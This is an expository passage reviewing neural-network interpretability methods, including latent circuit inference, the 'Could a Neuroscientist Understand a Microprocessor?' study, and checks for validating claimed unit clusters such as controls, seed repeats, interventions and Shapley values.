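Low rank also makes a fitted network easier to analyse. If a network has 100 units that each replace negative values with zero, there are about $10^{30}$ combinations of active and silent units, and any of them could contain a fixed point. Pals and colleagues proved that a rank-two network of this size without outside input can reach at most 5,051 of these combinations, so a computer can check them all.

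### The latent circuit

Langdon and Engel (2025), in *Latent circuit inference from heterogeneous neural responses during cognitive tasks*, developed a method for networks whose weights need not have low rank. They assume that the activity $y$ of $N$ units comes from a much smaller circuit with $n$ nodes:

$$y = Qx$$

Here $x$ is the activity of the nodes, and each column of $Q$ lists how strongly one node contributes to each unit. The columns have length 1 and are at right angles to one another. A unit can reflect several nodes, so the method allows for mixed selectivity. If each unit reflected only one node, and all units with the same node reflected it equally, the circuit would be a cluster-level model.

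The nodes form a recurrent circuit of their own, which receives the task's inputs $u$ and has to produce its outputs $z$:

$$x' = -x + f(wx + w_{\text{in}}u), \qquad z = w_{\text{out}}x$$

The function $f$ replaces negative values with zero. A computer adjusts $Q$ and the three sets of weights together to minimise

$$L = \sum_{k,t}\left(\lVert y_{kt}-Qx_{kt}\rVert^2 + \lVert z_{kt}-w_{\text{out}}x_{kt}\rVert^2\right)$$

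over all trials $k$ and times $t$. The first term penalises errors in reproducing the large network's activity, and the second penalises errors in performing the task. PCA has no equivalent of the second term, and its components don't have to influence one another in any particular way. The latent circuit has to generate its activity from the task's inputs alone.

If the large network follows the same kind of equation, with recurrent weights $W$, the two sets of weights are related. Substituting $y = Qx$ into the large network's equation and multiplying by $Q^{\top}$ gives

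$$Q^{\top}f(WQx + W_{\text{in}}u) = f(wx + w_{\text{in}}u)$$

Where all the inputs to $f$ are positive, $f$ changes nothing and can be removed from both sides. Matching the terms in $x$ then gives

$$Q^{\top}WQ = w$$

This relation is only approximate, because the fit is never perfect and a simple task doesn't drive the network through enough different states to determine every term. It still provides a useful test. The fitting procedure uses only the network's activity and outputs, so a researcher can afterwards calculate $Q^{\top}WQ$ from the real weights and check whether it resembles the fitted $w$.

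The same relation turns a change in one link of the small circuit into a change in the large network. To change the link from node $j$ to node $i$ by $\delta$, a researcher adds the rank-one matrix $\delta\,q_i q_j^{\top}$ to $W$, where $q_i$ and $q_j$ are columns of $Q$.

For example, suppose that four units reflect two nodes, with $q_1 = (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5)$ and $q_2 = (0.5, 0.5, -0.5, -0.5)$. Weakening the link from node 1 to node 2 by 1 means adding

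$$-q_2q_1^{\top} = \begin{pmatrix} -0.25 & -0.25 & -0.25 & -0.25\\ -0.25 & -0.25 & -0.25 & -0.25\\ 0.25 & 0.25 & 0.25 & 0.25\\ 0.25 & 0.25 & 0.25 & 0.25 \end{pmatrix}$$

All 16 weights change, but the other three links between the nodes (including each node's link to itself) stay the same. Lesioning a single unit or connection would not have this effect.

### Testing the circuit in a trained network

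Langdon and Engel tested the method on a network of 50 units, 40 excitatory and 10 inhibitory. In each trial, a cue determined whether the network had to judge the motion or the colour of a stimulus. Rightward motion or red meant "choose right", and leftward motion or green meant "choose left". The network had to ignore the irrelevant feature even when it indicated the opposite choice.

The fitted circuit had eight nodes: two for context, two for motion, two for colour and two for the choice. It explained 96 percent of the variance in the network's activity on test data. Eight principal components explained 97.9 percent, so requiring the variables to form a working circuit reduced the variance explained only slightly.

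In the fitted circuit, each sensory node excited the matching choice node, and each context node inhibited the two sensory nodes for the irrelevant feature. In a motion trial, for example, the motion-context node suppressed the nodes for red and green, so colour could not affect the choice. Neuroscientists had proposed similar mechanisms in small models built by hand.

The network's weights had the same pattern. When Langdon and Engel calculated $Q^{\top}WQ$, its entries had a correlation of 0.89 with the links of the fitted circuit.

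They then changed the large network's weights to test two of the circuit's predictions:

| Link weakened | Predicted effect |
|---|---|
| Motion context inhibits the colour nodes | Colour affects choices in motion trials |
| Red excites the right-choice node | Fewer right choices in colour trials |

Both predictions were correct. These tests are more informative than switching off a cluster and measuring the loss of accuracy, because each prediction specified a particular kind of error, and general damage to the network would be unlikely to produce both kinds.

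The requirement to perform the task might produce the same mechanism in a circuit whatever activity it is fitted to. To test this, Langdon and Engel shuffled the network's responses between trial conditions and fitted new circuits to them. These circuits could still perform the task, but their connections differed more from the best original fit than those of other circuits fitted to the real responses. The network's activity therefore constrained the fitted circuit's connections beyond what the task required.

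### Different networks, similar circuits

Langdon and Engel repeated the procedure on 200 networks that started from different random weights. They fitted 100 circuits to each network and kept the ten that best matched held-out data. For a given network, the links of the best circuit had an average correlation of 0.98 with those of the other nine. This consistency depends on discarding the 90 worst fits, many of which had not reached a good solution.

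Links varied about four times as much between networks as between fits to the same network. The circuits fell into three groups, all of which suppressed the irrelevant feature. In the largest group, the links for the two contexts and the two choices had similar strengths. In the other two, the context nodes inhibited some sensory nodes more strongly, and those nodes also excited themselves more strongly, which compensated for the inhibition.

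The researchers had specified three groups when they sorted the circuits, but a separate test showed that the differences between them mattered. They kept the links of a circuit fitted to one network fixed and fitted only $Q$ to another network. The fit was significantly worse when the two networks came from different groups. A circuit that could perform the task therefore did not necessarily explain a network's activity.

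### The same circuit in monkeys

Researchers had earlier recorded neurons in the prefrontal cortex of two monkeys doing a similar task. Langdon and Engel fitted latent circuits to the average responses of 483 neurons in one monkey and 323 in the other. In these circuits, context nodes again inhibited the irrelevant sensory nodes.

The evidence is weaker than in the artificial network. The circuits explained 88 and 76 percent of the variance within the subspaces defined by $Q$, but those subspaces contained only 11 and 7 percent of the neurons' total variance. The researchers had also removed about half of the variance as noise before fitting. A small part of the activity is therefore consistent with this circuit, but the rest could reflect other mechanisms.

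Langdon and Engel could not change the monkeys' neural connections, so they examined the monkeys' errors. If suppression keeps the irrelevant feature from influencing the choice, it should be weaker when a monkey makes an error. Among trials in which the two features favoured opposite choices, suppression was significantly weaker in error trials than in correct ones, in both monkeys and both contexts. This links the subspace to behaviour, though a third factor, such as inattention, could separately weaken suppression and cause errors.

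### Signals that a network doesn't use

Earlier analyses of the same monkey recordings instead looked for directions in neural activity that correlated with each feature, and found that the prefrontal cortex represented irrelevant features almost as strongly as relevant ones. When Langdon and Engel set all the links between nodes to zero, their method also found much less suppression of irrelevant features. The data contain some directions in which irrelevant features are suppressed and others in which they mostly are not, and the method determines which kind a researcher finds.

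They used the artificial network to test which kind affected behaviour. They trained a linear decoder, a weighted sum of the units' activity, to predict the strength and direction of the motion. The motion signal was as strong in colour trials as in motion trials along the decoder's axis, but it was suppressed in colour trials along the latent circuit's motion axis.

Langdon and Engel then pushed the network's activity along each axis by the same amount. Pushing along the latent circuit's axis towards "right" shifted the network's choices in motion trials. Pushing along the decoder's axis had little effect, even though that axis carried a clear motion signal.

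A decoder can easily find a signal that doesn't affect the network's choice. Suppose unit 1 carries motion in motion trials and is silent in colour trials, while unit 2 carries motion in both. Only unit 1 affects the choice. A decoder trained on all the trials will rely entirely on unit 2, because unit 2 predicts motion perfectly, but changing unit 2 will never change the choice.

Clustering by correlation has the same weakness. If half the trials are motion trials, the two units have a correlation of 0.71, so most methods would put them in the same group. Linear probes in language models are limited in the same way. A successful probe shows that information is present, but a researcher has to change the activity to find out whether the model uses it.

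### How the activation function changes the circuit

Networks can also ignore an irrelevant feature without the suppression mechanism. In *Single-unit activations confer inductive biases for emergent circuit solutions to cognitive tasks*, Tolmachev and Engel (2025) trained networks of 100 units, each with one of three activation functions: ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero; a sigmoid, with outputs between 0 and 1; and tanh, with outputs between −1 and 1. For each function, they trained 100 networks with unrestricted recurrent weights and 100 in which each unit was either excitatory or inhibitory.

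They fitted latent circuits to the ten best networks of each type, giving each circuit the same activation function as its network. In ReLU and sigmoid networks, context nodes inhibited the irrelevant sensory nodes, as in the earlier study. Tanh networks instead made the irrelevant nodes so active that further input barely changed their activity.

For example, suppose that the context gives an irrelevant tanh node an input of 3 and the relevant node an input of −3. Before the stimulus, their activities are 0.995 and −0.995, which cancel in the output. A stimulus that adds 3 to each input raises the irrelevant node's activity only to 1.000, but it raises the relevant node's activity to 0, a large change that later nodes can use.

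These mechanisms should respond differently to irrelevant stimuli stronger than any in training. If a ReLU node receives inhibition of −2, a stimulus of 1 leaves it silent, but a stimulus of 3 gives it an activity of 1. A tanh node already near its maximum barely responds to a stimulus in the same direction, however strong. Tolmachev and Engel confirmed both predictions. Strong irrelevant stimuli affected the choices of ReLU and sigmoid networks but not those of tanh networks. They note that strong irrelevant stimuli also affect people, as in the Stroop test, where a word such as "red" printed in blue makes it harder to name the ink colour.

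The accuracy of the fits also depended on the type of network. The table shows how much of the variance in activity the circuits explained:

| Activation function | Unrestricted weights | Excitatory and inhibitory units |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 71% | 81% |
| Sigmoid | 75% | 81% |
| Tanh | 89% | 92% |

The circuits reproduced 95 to 97 percent of the variance in the target outputs in every case. A circuit can therefore perform a task almost perfectly while missing more than a quarter of the large network's activity, so good performance does not show that the circuit has captured everything the network does.

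Tolmachev and Engel found that activity also differed between activation functions in two other tasks. In the task with two contexts, the circuits differed too. The choice of activation function can therefore determine the mechanism that neuroscientists find when they use trained networks as models of the brain, though many of them treat it as a technical detail. A mechanism found in a small ReLU network may also be absent from a language model that uses a different activation function.

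### What a transformer version would need

A latent circuit for a transformer would need different equations, because no fixed set of weights acts repeatedly. But all the layers share one residual stream, so one $Q$ could describe a few task variables throughout the model. If $y_s$ and $y_t$ are the residual stream vectors at two positions and $y = Qx$, the score that determines how much a head at position $t$ attends to position $s$ is

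$$y_t^{\top}W_{QK}\,y_s = x_t^{\top}\left(Q^{\top}W_{QK}Q\right)x_s$$

In GPT-2 small, $W_{QK}$ is a 768 × 768 matrix with 589,824 entries, while the matrix in brackets has only 64 when there are eight variables. Another small matrix, $Q^{\top}W_{OV}Q$, would describe how the information that the head moves changes each variable. A researcher could change one entry, make the matching rank-one change to the head's weights, and check whether the model's answers change as predicted.

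The blocks of ordinary units would be harder to reduce, because they apply an activation function to thousands of units separately. The researcher would have to fit a small block that has the same effect on the chosen variables. The part of the residual stream outside the subspace also causes problems, because transformers rescale the whole vector before each layer uses it. Suppose the part inside the subspace has length 3 and the part outside has length 4. Dividing by the total length of 5 scales the inside part to 0.6. If the outside part doubles, the inside part shrinks to 0.35, although none of the chosen variables has changed. A narrow task with very similar prompts would reduce this problem.

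Researchers studying circuits in transformers usually select parts of the existing model instead of fitting a new one. Arora and colleagues define a circuit as a sparse subgraph of the model's computation, meaning a small set of its components and the connections between them. Selecting parts this way shows which ones matter, but they keep their original size and complexity.

*Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) applies this approach to a two-layer transformer, which it treats as a graph of six nodes: the input representation, two attention blocks, two blocks of ordinary units and the output. To find the important connections, the researchers replaced the vector sent along each one with its average and measured how much the prediction changed. With minor adjustments, models restricted to the important connections kept much of their performance. One of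 the circuits was an induction head, but it sent information through a block of ordinary units that induction heads don't need. A latent circuit might not show this extra step, because it describes how variables affect one another rather than the route information takes through the model.

*Beyond Patching* (2026) is one of two other methods that use low-rank structure. It rewords each prompt several ways without changing its meaning and calculates gradients, which measure how small changes in the weights would affect the model's answer. It then looks for a few directions that the gradients share and uses them to rank attention heads and parts of the feed-forward blocks. This gives a list of candidate circuit components but no equations for how they interact.

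*Interpretable sparse fine-tuning with TopKLoRA enables faithful circuit discovery* (2026) comes closer to the rank-one changes in Langdon and Engel's method. It fine-tunes a model by adding small components that each read from one direction and write to another. Researchers can then identify which components produce the new behaviour. These components explain what the model learned during fine-tuning, whereas a latent circuit explains weights the network already had.

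Circuits made of sparse autoencoder features are much larger than a latent circuit. In a test on Gemma-2-2B, *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) found that between about 10,700 and 31,100 features per example could receive a nonzero score for their effect on the answer. The autoencoders don't reproduce the model's activity exactly, so the researchers added back the difference from the original run and kept it fixed while they switched features off. A feature circuit tested this way still depends on activity it doesn't explain, whereas Langdon and Engel's eight nodes had to generate their own activity and perform the task without anything added from the original network.

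## Trying the methods on systems that are already understood

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tested the methods of neuroscience on a computer chip. Engineers know how a chip works, from the flow of instructions down to each transistor. Researchers can therefore check the methods' results against a known answer, which they can't do with a brain.

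### A chip in place of a brain

Jonas and Kording chose the MOS 6502, a processor used in early home computers and, in a nearly identical version, in an Atari games console. Another team had photographed the chip under a microscope, mapped its 3,510 transistors and their connections, and written a simulator. Jonas and Kording simulated ten seconds each of Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. Nobody played the games, so the recordings mostly show them starting up.

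Jonas and Kording wanted to know whether the methods would lead a researcher towards the known description of how the chip works. The chip reads an instruction from memory, decodes it, and switches on the parts that carry it out. These include registers, which each hold one byte, and an arithmetic unit, which adds and subtracts. The arithmetic unit contains adders, which are made of logic gates, which are made of transistors.

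They counted each switch of a transistor from off to on as a spike. The table compares their results with the known design:

| Method | Result | Known design |
|---|---|---|
| Clustering transistors by their wiring | Several types, including one that stores information | Only one physical type of transistor |
| Lesioning one transistor at a time | 186 transistors that only one game needs | Transistors form general parts such as adders |
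| Measuring tuning | Some transistors strongly tuned to the brightness of the latest pixel | The five examples shown don't directly control brightness |
| Pairwise correlations | Very weak for most pairs, but strong coordination across 64 transistors | Simple, fixed interactions |
| Averaging activity within regions | Rhythms that differ between regions | By-products of the computation |
| Testing whether one region's past predicts another's future | Some real links, but no link from the accumulator (a register that holds results) to the other registers in Pitfall | The accumulator does affect the other registers |
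| Dimensionality reduction | Components that follow the clock and the signal for reading or writing memory | Both signals exist, but they don't explain how the chip processes instructions |

The researchers lesioned each transistor by forcing it to stay on, then checked whether each game still drew its first frame. Of these lesions, 1,560 stopped all three games, 200 stopped two, and 186 stopped only one. No transistor is specialised for a game, so it would be a mistake to call those whose lesions stopped only Donkey Kong "Donkey Kong transistors".

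A fault in an adder shows how the mistake can arise. Suppose the adder can no longer carry into the highest of a byte's eight bits, which is worth 128. It still adds 30 and 20 correctly, but 100 + 50 gives 22 instead of 150. If Donkey Kong is the only game that adds numbers that large while starting up, it will be the only one that fails.

The pairwise correlations resembled those in the salamander retina, where treating cells as independent also worked for pairs but failed badly for groups. Since the chip's interactions are so simple, this pattern is weak evidence about how a system's parts interact. The average activity of each region also had a roughly power-law spectrum, which some neuroscientists take as a sign that a system is near a critical point. Jonas and Kording doubt that this explanation fits a processor.

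"Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" reduced the dimensionality of the chip's activity with non-negative matrix factorisation, which approximates an activity matrix as the product of two smaller matrices with no negative entries. It used six components because six gave the most interpretable result, then compared each with 25 known signals. With 150 comparisons, a few moderate matches would mean little. The matches with the clock and the read-write signal were strong, but a researcher who didn't already know what those signals did would have learned only that something in the chip was regular.

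### Why the methods fell short

Several of the results were true, and the wiring map was good enough to build the simulator. But Jonas and Kording found that none of the methods revealed the chip's hierarchy of parts. One reason is that every game uses many functions at once. They suggest that lesions would have been more informative if they had controlled which code the chip was running, for example by using a program that only adds numbers to find which transistors addition needs. Researchers can easily control a language model's input in a similar way. Wang, for example, gave GPT-2 repeated random tokens to isolate its ability to continue a sequence.

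The researchers also had no hypotheses about the processor's design. They say they could have searched for adders if they had known that processors contain them. Their dimensionality reduction was linear and could not represent parts within parts. *Neurophysiology practice and the complexity of sensory cortex* gives another explanation, treating the study as an example of generalising too far from the inputs a researcher happened to test.

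Jonas and Kording acknowledge that brains differ from chips in ways that could affect the results. Neurons are noisy, brains have a lot of redundancy, and undamaged regions can take over from damaged ones. More than half of the single-transistor lesions stopped at least one game, whereas the people in Hebb's examples had high IQ scores despite losing large parts of the brain. Brains also evolved, while a small team designed the chip over a few years.

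Some of these differences should have made the chip easier to analyse. It has no noise and only one type of element instead of hundreds, and the researchers could record or change every part of it. The experiment is therefore good evidence that complete data aren't enough, but weaker evidence that the same methods would fail on a brain, particularly in experiments designed to isolate one function.

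### Artificial networks as a testing ground

*Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks* (Lindsay, 2022) proposes artificial neural networks as a test system closer to the brain. Their units work somewhat like neurons, and their connections come from training rather than from a designer. Because researchers have full access to the network, they can't blame a failed explanation on a region they didn't record.

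Nobody knows in advance what algorithm a trained network uses, which might seem to make it a poor test. Lindsay considers this an advantage, because researchers who know the answer can steer an analysis towards it without noticing. Artificial data with a simple planted structure also favour methods that find simple structures. Instead of comparing the result with a known design, Lindsay would use it to predict the outcome of a new experiment, and would grade each method on a four-step scale:

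1. The result is null or impossible to interpret.
2. The result gives some intuition but doesn't suggest a specific experiment.
3. The result suggests a specific experiment.
4. The experiment confirms the prediction.

Lindsay's example is a network that identifies handwritten digits despite several kinds of image noise. A researcher can use demixed PCA to look for components of activity that each depend on one variable, here either the digit or the kind of noise. Suppose one unit's activity is 2 for a clean image of the digit 3 and 4 for a noisy one, and 6 for a clean image of the digit 8 and 8 for a noisy one. Its total variance is 5, of which the digit accounts for 4 and the noise for 1. If the method separates the two variables across the whole layer, the researcher can remove the noise components and predict that accuracy will rise.

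If accuracy rose, the method would reach the fourth step. If accuracy fell, later layers might be using information about the noise to correct for it. The components would still describe the activity accurately, but the researcher's explanation of what they do would be wrong.

The test also has to suit the method. Lindsay considers noise correlations hard to test this way, because most artificial networks have no noise of their own, and expects graph methods to benefit most from tests on recurrent networks. Lindsay recommends choosing the methods and networks in advance and publishing every result, so that researchers don't report only successes.

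Lindsay and Bau (2023) similarly argue in *Testing Methods of Neural Systems Understanding* that applying neuroscience methods to artificial networks would provide a "much-needed test" of the methods, regardless of what else it revealed about brains or the networks.

Few studies have tested correlation or clustering methods against a known answer. Mölter and colleagues planted assemblies in simulated brain recordings, and Li and colleagues compared communities of attention heads with a known circuit in GPT-2. A test with planted groups also needs a rule for which groupings count as correct. In the four-unit network described earlier, A and B share an input while A and C share an output, so a test that accepted only one of these groupings would penalise methods designed to find the other.

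### Saying what kind of explanation a cluster gives

He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024), in *Multilevel Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks*, recommend that researchers state what kind of question a study answers. They use three levels of analysis from the neuroscientist David Marr, which they illustrate with a cash register:

| Level | Question | Cash register |
|---|---|---|
| Computational | What does the system do? | It adds prices |
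| Algorithmic | What steps and representations does it use? | It adds decimal digits from right to left and carries |
| Implementation | Which physical parts carry out the steps? | Gears or electronic circuits |

The transistor lesions gave results about implementation. They identified some parts without showing what steps those parts carry out. Finding a cluster in a neural network has the same limitation. Knowing the algorithm, for example that an adder carries from one bit to the next, explains why a fault affects some sums but not others.

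He and colleagues argue that interpretability researchers have concentrated on implementation and should first study behaviour more carefully. For example, researchers should define deception and measure when a model deceives before looking for the units behind it. The neuroscientist György Buzsáki recommends the opposite order, starting with the activity of neurons, because everyday psychological terms may not match what the brain does.

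He and colleagues also recommend encoding models, which predict activity from known features and are still rare in interpretability research. Researchers could use them to test a cluster's label. If a cluster is labelled "dates" but the presence of a date predicts only 20 percent of the variance in its average activity, the label leaves most of that variance unexplained.

### Checking a claimed cluster

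Suppose a researcher finds 40 units in a language model whose activities are correlated, and claims that they handle dates. Five checks would catch different mistakes:

| Check | Mistakes it catches |
|---|---|
| Compare with untrained networks | The cluster comes from the inputs, the architecture or the clustering algorithm |
| Vary the inputs | The units correlate only because two features occur together in the chosen texts |
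| Repeat over random seeds | The cluster is an accident of one training run |
| Intervene | The cluster contains information that the model doesn't use |
| Predict behaviour on new inputs | The explanation fits only the cases already examined |

For the first check, the researcher should repeat the whole search in each untrained network, rather than just measuring the same 40 units, because a search will find some group in any network. If none of 20 untrained networks produces as strong a cluster as the trained one, the probability of that happening by chance is 1 in 21, about 5 percent.

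Untrained networks are often too weak a baseline. *Circular and unified analysis in network neuroscience* warns that researchers can mistake existing knowledge for a new discovery, and estimates that this problem has affected more than three thousand studies in a decade. It recommends including existing knowledge in the comparison model. In a transformer, for example, a second comparison could shuffle units only within layers, to account for the effect of depth.

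Varying the inputs can separate features that usually occur together. Suppose one unit responds to dates and another to place names. If half of the news passages contain both and half contain neither, the two units have a correlation of 1. If equal numbers of passages contain both, only a date, only a place name, and neither, the correlation is zero. Researchers should therefore test whether the units still cluster in other kinds of text, and in texts written to separate the features.

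Repeating the analysis over random seeds means training new networks from different starting weights. Unit 17 in one network doesn't correspond to unit 17 in another, so the researcher has to match clusters by how they respond to the same texts. This check can't replace the first two because all the networks receive the same training data, so a cluster that recurs may still reflect the texts rather than anything the networks compute.

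A cluster that doesn't recur may still be real. Different mechanisms can perform the same function, as He and colleagues point out, and Langdon and Engel's 200 networks fell into three groups with different circuits. Such a cluster can explain the network it came from, but other networks may not have it. Training many copies of a large language model is too expensive for most researchers, who would have to use smaller models or ones that others have already trained.

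### Choosing the right intervention

A cluster can pass the first three checks and still have no effect on the model's answers, just as many highly selective units in image classifiers turned out to be unimportant.

The intervention needs a control. *Grounding Neuroscience in Behavioral Changes using Artificial Neural Networks* (Lindsay, 2023) describes an experiment on networks learning to combine behaviours they had already learned. Switching off units that encoded the expected value of actions slowed this learning, but switching off non-specific units did not. The control sets for the date cluster should match it in number of units, layers and level of activity.

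Testing a second function gives stronger evidence. If switching off one cluster impairs dates but not arithmetic, and switching off another does the reverse, the result is called a double dissociation. Driscoll and colleagues' lesions produced one for two types of stimulus. The Transmitter's *Can an emerging field called ‘neural systems understanding’ explain the brain?* describes another from Katharina Dobs and colleagues, who trained a network to recognise 450 types of object and the faces of 1,700 celebrities. Switching off some units impaired recognition of only faces or only objects, while damaging an early layer impaired both equally.

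Dobs's team also trained a network to categorise food and found separate units for it, which they hadn't expected because neuroscientists had no evidence of a food area in the visual cortex. Other researchers have since found areas specialised for food in the human brain. The team concluded that networks develop specialised parts whenever they have to do two or more tasks well. Separate units for faces therefore don't show that faces are a special kind of input.

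Switching off one part at a time can also mislead. In *Systematic Perturbation of an Artificial Neural Network*, Fakhar and Hilgetag (2021) exhaustively lesioned a small network that played an arcade game. Single lesions gave biased results and missed important details that lesioning several parts at once revealed.

Suppose a network works only if unit A and at least one of units B and C are intact. Single lesions suggest that A does everything, because removing B or C alone has no effect. A fairer method starts with all three units off, switches them on one at a time in every possible order, and credits the unit that makes the network start working. A gets the credit in four of the six orders, and B and C in one each. A unit's average credit across all the orders is called its Shapley value.

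Testing every combination becomes impractical as the number of units grows. Three units have only eight combinations of on and off, but the 30 heads in Wang's community have more than a billion, so a researcher would have to test a random sample. He and colleagues add that language models can partly compensate for internal changes, which can hide the effect of an intervention.

### Predicting a new case

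Before the last check, the researcher should write down on which new inputs the cluster will have an effect and what errors changing it will cause. "Accuracy will fall" is too vague. Langdon and Engel made a more specific prediction, that weakening a particular link would let colour influence decisions about motion.

The chip shows why this check is necessary even after a successful intervention. A "Donkey Kong transistor" passes a lesion test in the three games, because only Donkey Kong fails without it. But the label gives no prediction for a fourth game. A researcher who instead proposes that the transistor helps to carry into the highest bit can predict that, without it, any program will still add 30 and 20 correctly but will get 22 when it adds 100 and 50.
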